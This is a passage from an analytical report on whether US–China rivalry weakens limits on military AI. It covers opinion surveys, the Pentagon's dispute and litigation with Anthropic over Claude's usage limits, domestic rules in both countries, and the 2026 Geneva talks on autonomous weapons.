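- one gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. People weakly agreed with both. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, lowering agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent.

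The article about staying ahead of China had no clear effect, but this does not show that belief in a rival is unimportant. Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had already heard that China was racing, so the experiment tested whether a further message changes people's minds once they believe in the race. The Musk result also needs repeating, because it is odd that his warning worked and Hawking's did not when both were about the same war.

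*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using autonomous weapons did not differ significantly according to whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This is compatible with Horowitz's results, because a hostile state does not necessarily have autonomous weapons itself. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries.

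The largest recent survey gives only weak support to the idea that fear of a rival drives opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. People rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

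A person's general view of AI best predicted their support for its military use. Each extra point of belief that AI benefits society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, each extra point of distrust of Russia was associated with about 0.05 points more support. How much people trusted China had no clear association with support anywhere, including in the United States and Taiwan.

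Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggested that these people may fear AI because it is powerful and want their own country to have it because others will, or that they may simply think AI is important. The survey did not ask what respondents thought other countries were building, so it cannot show whether beliefs about rivals explain the result.

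There is less evidence about professionals. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* reports a survey of American national security practitioners between April and July 2026, in which 72 per cent ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats. Someone with this worry could want either fewer limits on American AI or stricter ones that keep it out of enemy hands. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested what makes officers at two American war colleges trust AI in strategic decisions, which is a different question from whether a rival makes them accept fewer limits.

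### How well does public opinion predict policy?

Public opinion has been a poor guide to policy on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International reported an Ipsos poll in 2019 in which 52 per cent of American and 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed such weapons. In a larger Ipsos poll the next year, covering nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, three quarters of those with a firm opinion were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). China and the United States both continued to develop autonomy for their weapons.

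The Chinese results also vary a good deal from poll to poll. Rosendorf and colleagues found more support for autonomous weapons in China than in the other three countries they surveyed, and Jungherr and colleagues found relatively high Chinese support for military AI in general. Differences in the questions may explain this. Online polls in China also reach a richer and better connected part of the population, and some respondents may be reluctant to criticise the PLA in a poll.

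Public opinion may have more influence on what officials will say. In February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out much the same two uses, but the Pentagon refused.

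### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for them already allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and attacking enemy computer networks. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" before Claude joined GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

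The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons for both. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, a government might lawfully buy millions of location records from an advertising company. Reading them all used to take too many analysts to be practical, but a model could use them to trace each person's movements.

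On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He made two threats that were hard to reconcile: to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something the country needs. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

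Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk.

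The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", meaning the war with Iran, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The appeals court ruled on a 2018 procurement law, while Lin had ruled on an older law and on the wider bans, so Anthropic could win one case and lose the other.

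On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

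### Was the dispute about China?

The government's stated case rested almost entirely on control of a supplier. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the bans. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memorandum, and Lin quoted its conclusion, in which he complained that Anthropic had:

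- insisted on terms stricter than the law;
- asked for a role in approving operations;
- attacked the Pentagon in the press;
- questioned the use of its model during a military operation.

Michael later explained that his remark about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, his objection was reasonable, since an officer under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. But the Pentagon could have rejected that procedure, or bought another model, without banning the company.

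The government also argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" during a war (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)), and Lin found that the company could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor change a model once it was running. By August the government had turned to a broader argument, that it could not trust Anthropic to build its models honestly. Two of the appeals judges had found this kind of distrust persuasive at the hearing in May, when they stressed that AI is unpredictable and one called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But that is true of every large language model, and the government admitted to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

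Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a better case for the government, arguing that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty an armed force faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic accepted from the start, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that the Pentagon may do so. Thayer's argument does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

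Competition with China probably contributed indirectly to the dispute. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause in the same January memorandum that called military AI a race, and a secretary who thinks he is in a race is likely to be less patient with a supplier's conditions. Congress had also written the older of the two laws in 2010 to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computers, so one of the powers Hegseth used existed because of fear of foreign rivals. But a defence secretary with no Chinese rival would still have disliked a supplier's veto, particularly during a war with Iran. The dispute is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon rejects limits it does not control, but weak evidence that belief in a rival was the reason.

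Anthropic's supporters also invoked competition. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, told the court that the sanctions would damage American competitiveness in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. They agreed with Anthropic that existing AI could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

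### Exceptions for a model the government needed

The ban weakened when agencies needed Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A New York Times report from August, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), says that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, kept access to the company's products. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos they would find it much harder to identify weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The government was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

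The air force also changed course. In mid-July it told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for the time being.

In these cases, belief in a rival helped a company that had set limits. Officials who feared falling behind wanted the best model available, even from a supplier their own department had called a threat. This gives the developer of a leading model some bargaining power, but that power may not last. The Pentagon has other suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei that none of them had raised the same concerns.

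### Which American limits remain?

A company's terms apply only to its own product, while the Pentagon's rules and acts of Congress cover every supplier. The best-known rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

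This explains much of the disagreement with Anthropic. If the Pentagon had wanted Claude to direct a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, the directive would have allowed it once senior officials had approved the design, but Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it. The directive is also a policy, not a law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it, although the Pentagon must report any change to Congress within 30 days.

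Congress gave other limits a firmer basis in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. According to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the act requires:

- a policy within 180 days on the security and governance of the Pentagon's AI, covering threats such as tampering with a model or tricking it with hidden instructions;
- a framework of security standards for AI, as an extension of the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules;
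- a team, by June 2026, to set standards for the performance, testing and ethical use of AI models.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these statutory requirements, but it could waive many of the Pentagon's own rules, such as the requirement in a 2024 testing manual that testers use data the developer did not train on. A model tested on pictures it was trained on will look better than it is. The act sets rules for how the Pentagon manages AI, but none of these provisions forbids a particular use, so Congress has not replaced the two limits that Anthropic wanted.

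Even so, Congress passed these requirements while most of its members saw China as the main competitor in AI. Belief in a race also did not stop the Trump administration from telling leading developers in August 2026 that the government would review their new models to make sure nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified systems.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) gives an older example from the arms race with the Soviet Union, when American nuclear researchers created the first formal methods of risk analysis. They wanted to keep the American lead, but they also had to live near the reactors and bombs they were building.

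### Limits inside China

A Chinese company could hardly have a public dispute like Anthropic's. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the courts answer to the Communist Party. A company can try to avoid military contracts, and some probably do so quietly to protect their foreign business. But a company could not expect a judge to rule that the defence minister had punished it for criticising him.

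The strongest Chinese limits come from the party's wish to stay in control. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow "core socialist values", and the more influential services need a security assessment. Complying takes developers time and effort, but the government has kept the rules despite the competition with the United States. The rules apply to public services and do not cover the PLA's use of models.

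The party's wish to control the PLA gives commanders a reason to keep people in charge of important decisions. A leader who distrusts his generals is unlikely to want software that could start a battle without his approval. Competition with the United States may barely weaken this limit, because the leadership's fear of losing control at home does not depend on US military purchases. PLA Daily has kept affirming the human commander's authority even as it called for faster adoption of AI after the war with Iran.

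This limit protects the party more than it protects civilians. An autonomous drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a landing craft does not threaten the leadership, so the party has less reason to restrict such drones. Because China is secretive, foreigners also might not notice if competition were weakening a limit. The available evidence on China is mostly what PLA writers say, while in the American case a court published the officials' own emails.

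### Is it a mistake to give up limits?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that belief in a rival does make limits at home harder to accept. He calls the idea that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that moving faster without them makes the country safer. He thinks all three are false and that countries that act on them will all end up more vulnerable.

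He disputes the assumption that a lead will last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. American experts told the New York Times in August 2026 that China was perhaps six months behind or less, which supports his point. But a short lead can be valuable. If a model finds a flaw in a military network six months before a rival's model could, defenders have six months to repair it. A one-month safety review would use up a sixth of that time.

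How much a review shrinks the American lead also depends on how China catches up. If Chinese developers learn partly from the answers of American models, a one-month delay in releasing an American model delays them too, so the lead would shrink by less than a month. It would shrink more if China were developing the same ability independently.

Abiri says that well-designed rules often help companies rather than slow them down, and gives environmental standards for cars as an example. The argument fits military software less well. Courtney found that the American services routinely take three to six months, or longer, to approve software for their networks, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target. Part of that delay adds no safety, because each service may repeat tests that another has already done. The Pentagon could save time without dropping the tests if the services accepted each other's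 results. An official told the New York Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release, so approval does not always have to be slow.

Abiri's argument is strongest where it disputes that dropping rules makes a country safer. A rule that stops an American model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects Americans whatever China does. Testing targeting software also benefits the United States whatever China does, because an army needs the software to be reliable. It makes sense for a country in a race to keep such limits even if its rival does not.

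The reply to Abiri is that other limits do put a country at a disadvantage when its rival doesn't keep them, such as limits on drones that keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio link. More regulation at home would not help American forces that faced such drones and had none of their own. Abiri writes mainly about rules for civilian AI and says much less about weapons whose value depends on what the enemy has.

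A rule can also burden one side more than the other. The government's new review of models exempts open models, including many Chinese ones, so American companies with closed models face a check that some Chinese competitors avoid. An executive told the New York Times that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. Open models would be difficult to cover because anyone can copy them once their developers publish them, but exempting them makes the review less fair and weakens the safety case for it.

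Competition with the PLA is a poor reason to reject Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because the ban takes nothing away from a force that has to find Chinese ships. Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous warfare, is a closer case. If Amodei was right that Claude could not do the job reliably, the Pentagon lost little by accepting the limit in early 2026. That reason will weaken as models improve, and a country that keeps the limit when its rivals do not may be at a military disadvantage.

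## How has the rivalry affected international rules on military AI?

There is still no treaty on military AI, and competition between China and the United States is only part of the reason. Russia did most of the blocking at the Geneva conference that ended on 21 November 2026, while the United States and several of its allies preferred voluntary guidelines. China was willing to accept a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that a treaty using its definition might not cover any weapon either country wants to build.

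The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The convention has a short general text and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as one from 1995 that bans lasers designed to blind people. Member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and most of them now want a new protocol.

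### What China has supported since 2018

In April 2018 China's delegation in Geneva said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Allowing development matters more for software than for most weapons, because an army could install a fully autonomous mode on its drones and leave it switched off until a war began.

China's working paper for the same meeting gave these weapons five basic characteristics:

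- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions and the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop abilities that people did not expect.

Very few weapons have all five characteristics in China's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. Most definitions of autonomous weapons would include a drone that circles for two hours and dives on the first enemy radar it recognises, because it selects and attacks its target without human approval. Under China's definition, the drone is not fully autonomous if its operator can call it back or if it attacks only radars. Commanders do not want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks whatever it meets, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban based on China's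 definition would therefore restrict China and the United States very little.

In July 2022 China used the same five characteristics to divide autonomous weapons into two groups. It proposed banning weapons that have these characteristics, which it called "unacceptable". "Acceptable" weapons can be highly autonomous, provided that humans keep control of them, can suspend them at any time and can use them lawfully. Many supporters of a treaty also want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they would ban far more. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). A drone that recognises soldiers and attacks them would be illegal under Türk's rule, but could be acceptable under China's if its operator could stop it at any time.

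In December 2021, China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in Geneva. He said that countries, "especially great powers, should exercise restraint" in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. He also said China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. China did not have military superiority over the United States, so this principle mainly restricted the United States.

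By October 2025 China backed negotiations on a binding agreement only "when the conditions are mature", according to a statement to the UN published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This wording lets China decide when that time has come. China's *Working paper* (2025) for a CCW meeting the next month described the convention as a platform for agreeing on "possible recommendations" about autonomous weapons, a much more modest aim than a ban.

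### The "Terminator" warning

China made its sharpest statement on 11 March 2026, during the American war with Iran and a week after the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran. He warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a loss of control, and that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* could come true. He said humans must keep the leading role ("human primacy" in the official English translation) and objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions about war.

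The defence ministry published the statement in Chinese and in a slightly different English version, which adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Chinese diplomats often use this phrase, so the addition probably does not indicate a different policy for foreigners. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), the state news agency's English report, leaves out the film.

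China's treaty proposals dealt only with weapons, but Jiang's statement also covered AI that influences decisions about war. That would include both the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and the planning software that the PLA has been trying to buy. China criticises the United States for using this kind of AI, but neither its 2018 nor its 2022 paper proposed a rule against it.

### What the United States has preferred

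American governments of both parties have argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. These laws require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, refrain from attacks they expect to cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions to reduce such harm. In 2018 the United States told the CCW's experts that autonomy could help with this. For example, a missile that recognises a tank may spare the bus beside it, while an older one would hit whatever was at its target coordinates.

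This is a serious argument, but existing law does not limit how long or how far a drone may search for targets to attack. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for enemy vehicles and attack any it finds. The officer must judge the danger to civilians beforehand, but that judgement becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies and the further it goes. Supporters of a treaty want limits on both time and distance.

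In 2023 the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that armed forces could not use lawfully. Those weapons are already illegal. The American and Chinese proposals therefore had a similar weakness, since each mostly banned things that were already illegal or that nobody wanted to do.

The main American alternative to a treaty was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out. It asks governments to take ten measures, which include:

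- reviewing whether new systems are lawful;
- having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
- testing systems throughout their working lives;
- training the people who use or approve them;
- keeping the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not. It has no legal force and no inspectors. But it is more demanding in practice than China's five characteristics, because a navy that followed it would have to test the radar-hunting drone properly, train its operators and make sure they could turn it off.

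The second Trump administration has been more hostile to international discussion of military AI. On 6 November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 166 to five, with five abstentions, for a resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It also voted against a second resolution, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

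The first resolution asked states to work on the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting on them. It did not limit what any army could do. American diplomats objected that it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Klare linked this objection to President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. China was not among the five opponents. At UN talks on the subject in June 2026, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

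### How the two countries voted and what they signed

The General Assembly has also voted every year since 2023 on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, which Austria introduces. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported that 164 states, including the United States, voted in favour in the first committee vote. According to the United Nations, five states including Russia voted against it, and eight including China abstained. China had called for a ban five years earlier, whereas this resolution only expressed concern and asked for a report.

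In November 2025 the committee voted 156 to five in favour, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution asked the CCW's experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation". The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support was similar in the 2026 vote, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows. These totals do not show how China and the United States voted, so they are evidence only of what most countries want.

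The rivalry's effect is easier to see at the summits on responsible military AI, where governments choose whether to endorse voluntary documents. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

| Occasion | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
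| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | Abstained | In favour |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Did not join | Joined |
| UN committee vote on military AI, November 2025 | Not among the opponents | Against |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |

About 60 countries supported the documents at each of the first two summits. In A Coruña, 85 countries attended but only 35 signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China stopped signing in 2024, while the United States was still taking part, and the United States withdrew its support later, after a change of president. Given this timing, the two governments do not appear to have refused in response to each other.

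Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in Spain, told the summit that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". In its account of the meeting, China also said that it would continue to make its forces more intelligent but would not take part in an AI arms race. Any country building up its forces can make both statements, because it sees its own programme as a response to its needs and attributes the race to others.

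### The experts' report of September 2026

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a draft list of what an agreement might contain. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, was not allowed to assume that the agreement would be a treaty. The outcome was still uncertain on the last day, 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats feared the United States and Russia would prevent a deal. The group then adopted its report by consensus, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

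The non-binding report describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had failed to agree on for years. It confirms that the laws of war apply and that complying with them requires human judgement and control. It also contains measures to reduce risks and to keep people responsible for what the weapons do.

A week later, member states gave their views on the report at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the report lacked guidance on how to apply human control in practice. But the American delegate praised the description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement as major advances.

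France and the United States both pointed out that the experts had not agreed on when a government must repeat the legal review of a weapon after modifying it. This matters a great deal for AI because a drone's recognition software could change every month, while a new missile may stay the same for ten years. Requiring a full review of each new version would make it much harder to meet Hegseth's target of giving American forces new models within 30 days. But if updates needed no review, an army could get approval for a cautious program and then replace it with a reckless one.

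The same meeting shows what the three largest military powers wanted from the November conference:

- Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It argued that existing law was enough, that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons, and that the expert group should remain a place for discussion.
- The United States wanted several more years, with more meetings and separate groups for legal and technical questions. It suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law. Its delegate did not rule out a treaty.
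- China spoke for less than a minute. It welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage, without asking for a treaty.

Austria and South Africa, by contrast, asked for a mandate to negotiate. If China had wanted to press the United States to accept a treaty, it could easily have done so here, but it did not.

### How the treaty mandate disappeared

On 22 October, 50 states including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico called for negotiations with a strict timetable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the group wanted experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls.

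The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico and NPR, reports that Russia also kept out observers such as the European Union and that delegates had to continue informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account is specific:

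1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. During Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and accepted an agreement with both binding and non-binding parts.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft told states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
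5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold attributes the last change to Russia, whose chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Because of the change, Russia can later argue that a list of good practices is enough, whereas Austria could have used the two o'clock text to insist that every draft contain some bans.

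The expert group has two years to work on the agreement and will report in 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision will again require consensus. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

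The optimistic view has some merit, because the experts' new mandate is to write an agreement, while their old one was to list what it might contain. But governments that opposed bans in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028, and armies will have had two more years to build weapons that a ban would require them to give up.

Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith while American delegates sought a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Løvold blames both countries in his title, but all the objections he describes from the last hours came from Russia. The United States avoided a commitment to binding rules, although it had to accept two years instead of five.

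China did not block the mandate in any of these accounts. The Guardian listed China, along with European countries, Ukraine and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being willing to accept one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, rather than China, led the campaign for a protocol.

### Would there be a treaty without the rivalry?

Even without the rivalry between the United States and China, countries probably would not have agreed on international rules for military AI in November 2026, because Russia would still have objected. Its reasons have little to do with that rivalry. Russia is fighting a war in Ukraine in which both sides depend on drones, and jamming gives each side a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link.

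Other opponents have their own reasons. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. South Korea faces a much larger North Korean army, and Turkey exports armed drones. India told the September meeting that states live in "different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Pakistan, its neighbour and rival, has long supported a ban.

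The Guardian also listed France and Germany among the countries that resisted, although both had signed the October call for negotiations. Politico reported more precisely that France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. They may have been accepting less to get an agreement rather than opposing a treaty.

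The American position also predates the current race. In 2018, when the Pentagon was using AI mainly to sort drone video, the United States was already arguing that existing law was sufficient, and it has never supported a ban. It changed its attitude to voluntary rules and UN discussions in 2025, but competition with China was already intense in 2024, when the United States was still signing summit documents. The new president's dislike of international institutions explains the timing better than the rivalry does, though the rivalry may have given his officials a stronger argument for what they already wanted to do.

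The rivalry could also affect the rules less directly, by discouraging American allies from signing a treaty that China rejects. Japan worries more about China than about almost any other country, and in September its delegate stressed the importance of keeping the major powers in the talks. If Japan signed a treaty and China did not, the treaty would restrict Japan but not China. Many other American allies can make the same calculation, and so can the United States. But Japan would face this problem even if China and the United States were on good terms, because it has its own dispute with China.

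Deciding by consensus also makes it hard to know what governments want. Once Russia made clear it would refuse, China could express willingness without risk, and the United States never had to decide whether to accept the two o'clock text. Both might have found the decision much harder if Russia had agreed.

Løvold and other campaigners now want to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments did this for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but China, Russia and the United States did not join either treaty. Such a treaty can still change behaviour by making a weapon shameful to use or difficult to sell. However, governments may leave it if they fear a rival. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

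### Does China mean what it says?

China's position may reflect its leaders' worry about losing control of weapons, a reading that has some support from other evidence. The party insists on controlling the armed forces, PLA Daily keeps affirming the human commander's authority, and Chinese specialists have written about weapons that might attack the wrong target or start a war. Since 2018, China has also repeated its concern about weapons that nobody can stop, through very different periods in its relations with the United States.

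Another reading is that China wants to hold back a stronger rival. Weaker powers have often proposed limits for this reason. Tsar Nicholas II called the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899 partly because Russia could not afford to match its neighbours' new artillery. China's appeals to "great powers" and its criticism of "absolute military superiority" fit this pattern. Most of the Chinese specialists Bresnick studied also thought the United States was ahead.

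But China's proposals would do little to restrain the United States. The Pentagon doesn't need a weapon with all five of the characteristics China lists, so the ban would leave Replicator's drones, Maven and almost everything else untouched. If China wanted to use a treaty to slow American forces, it would define autonomous weapons broadly and accept the same limits on its own forces. It has instead defined them narrowly, which suggests that it cares more about protecting the PLA's freedom than about restricting the Pentagon's.

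China could still gain a reputation as the responsible power. Jiang's warning about *The Terminator* committed China to nothing and embarrassed the Pentagon during a public fight with a supplier. But reputation doesn't fully explain China's behavior. Once the United States had refused to sign in A Coruña, China could have signed a voluntary text and taken the credit, but it chose not to. One reason, according to Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, is that China is catching up quickly in military AI and wants room to develop and deploy it.

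The evidence therefore fits a government that would welcome a ban on the most dangerous weapons, enjoys criticising the United States and does not intend to give up anything useful. The next two years will provide a better test. If China offers to widen its definition, for example to cover weapons that an operator could stop in theory but would not have time to, it will be accepting a limit on weapons the PLA might want.

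A Chinese proposal could still be useful even if its motive were selfish. The 1899 Hague conference produced rules on the treatment of prisoners that later treaties built on, even though it did not limit artillery. A proposal's value to other countries depends on whether it restricts both sides and whether anyone can verify that they comply.

### Do voluntary rules protect a Western lead?

Jin also reported that China suspects vague principles in the summit declarations, such as "responsible use", could preserve Western dominance in technology and restrict developing countries' choices. China also objects that the declarations do nothing to offset the advantages of countries that started early.

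A version of this complaint is reasonable. The United States had the advantage of drafting the Political Declaration, which it wrote soon after revising its own directive on autonomous weapons, and the two have much in common. A country that joins accepts roughly the reviews and tests that the Pentagon already had, so the United States had to change very little, while others had more to do. A military with experienced testers and plenty of combat data can also meet such standards more easily than one without them.

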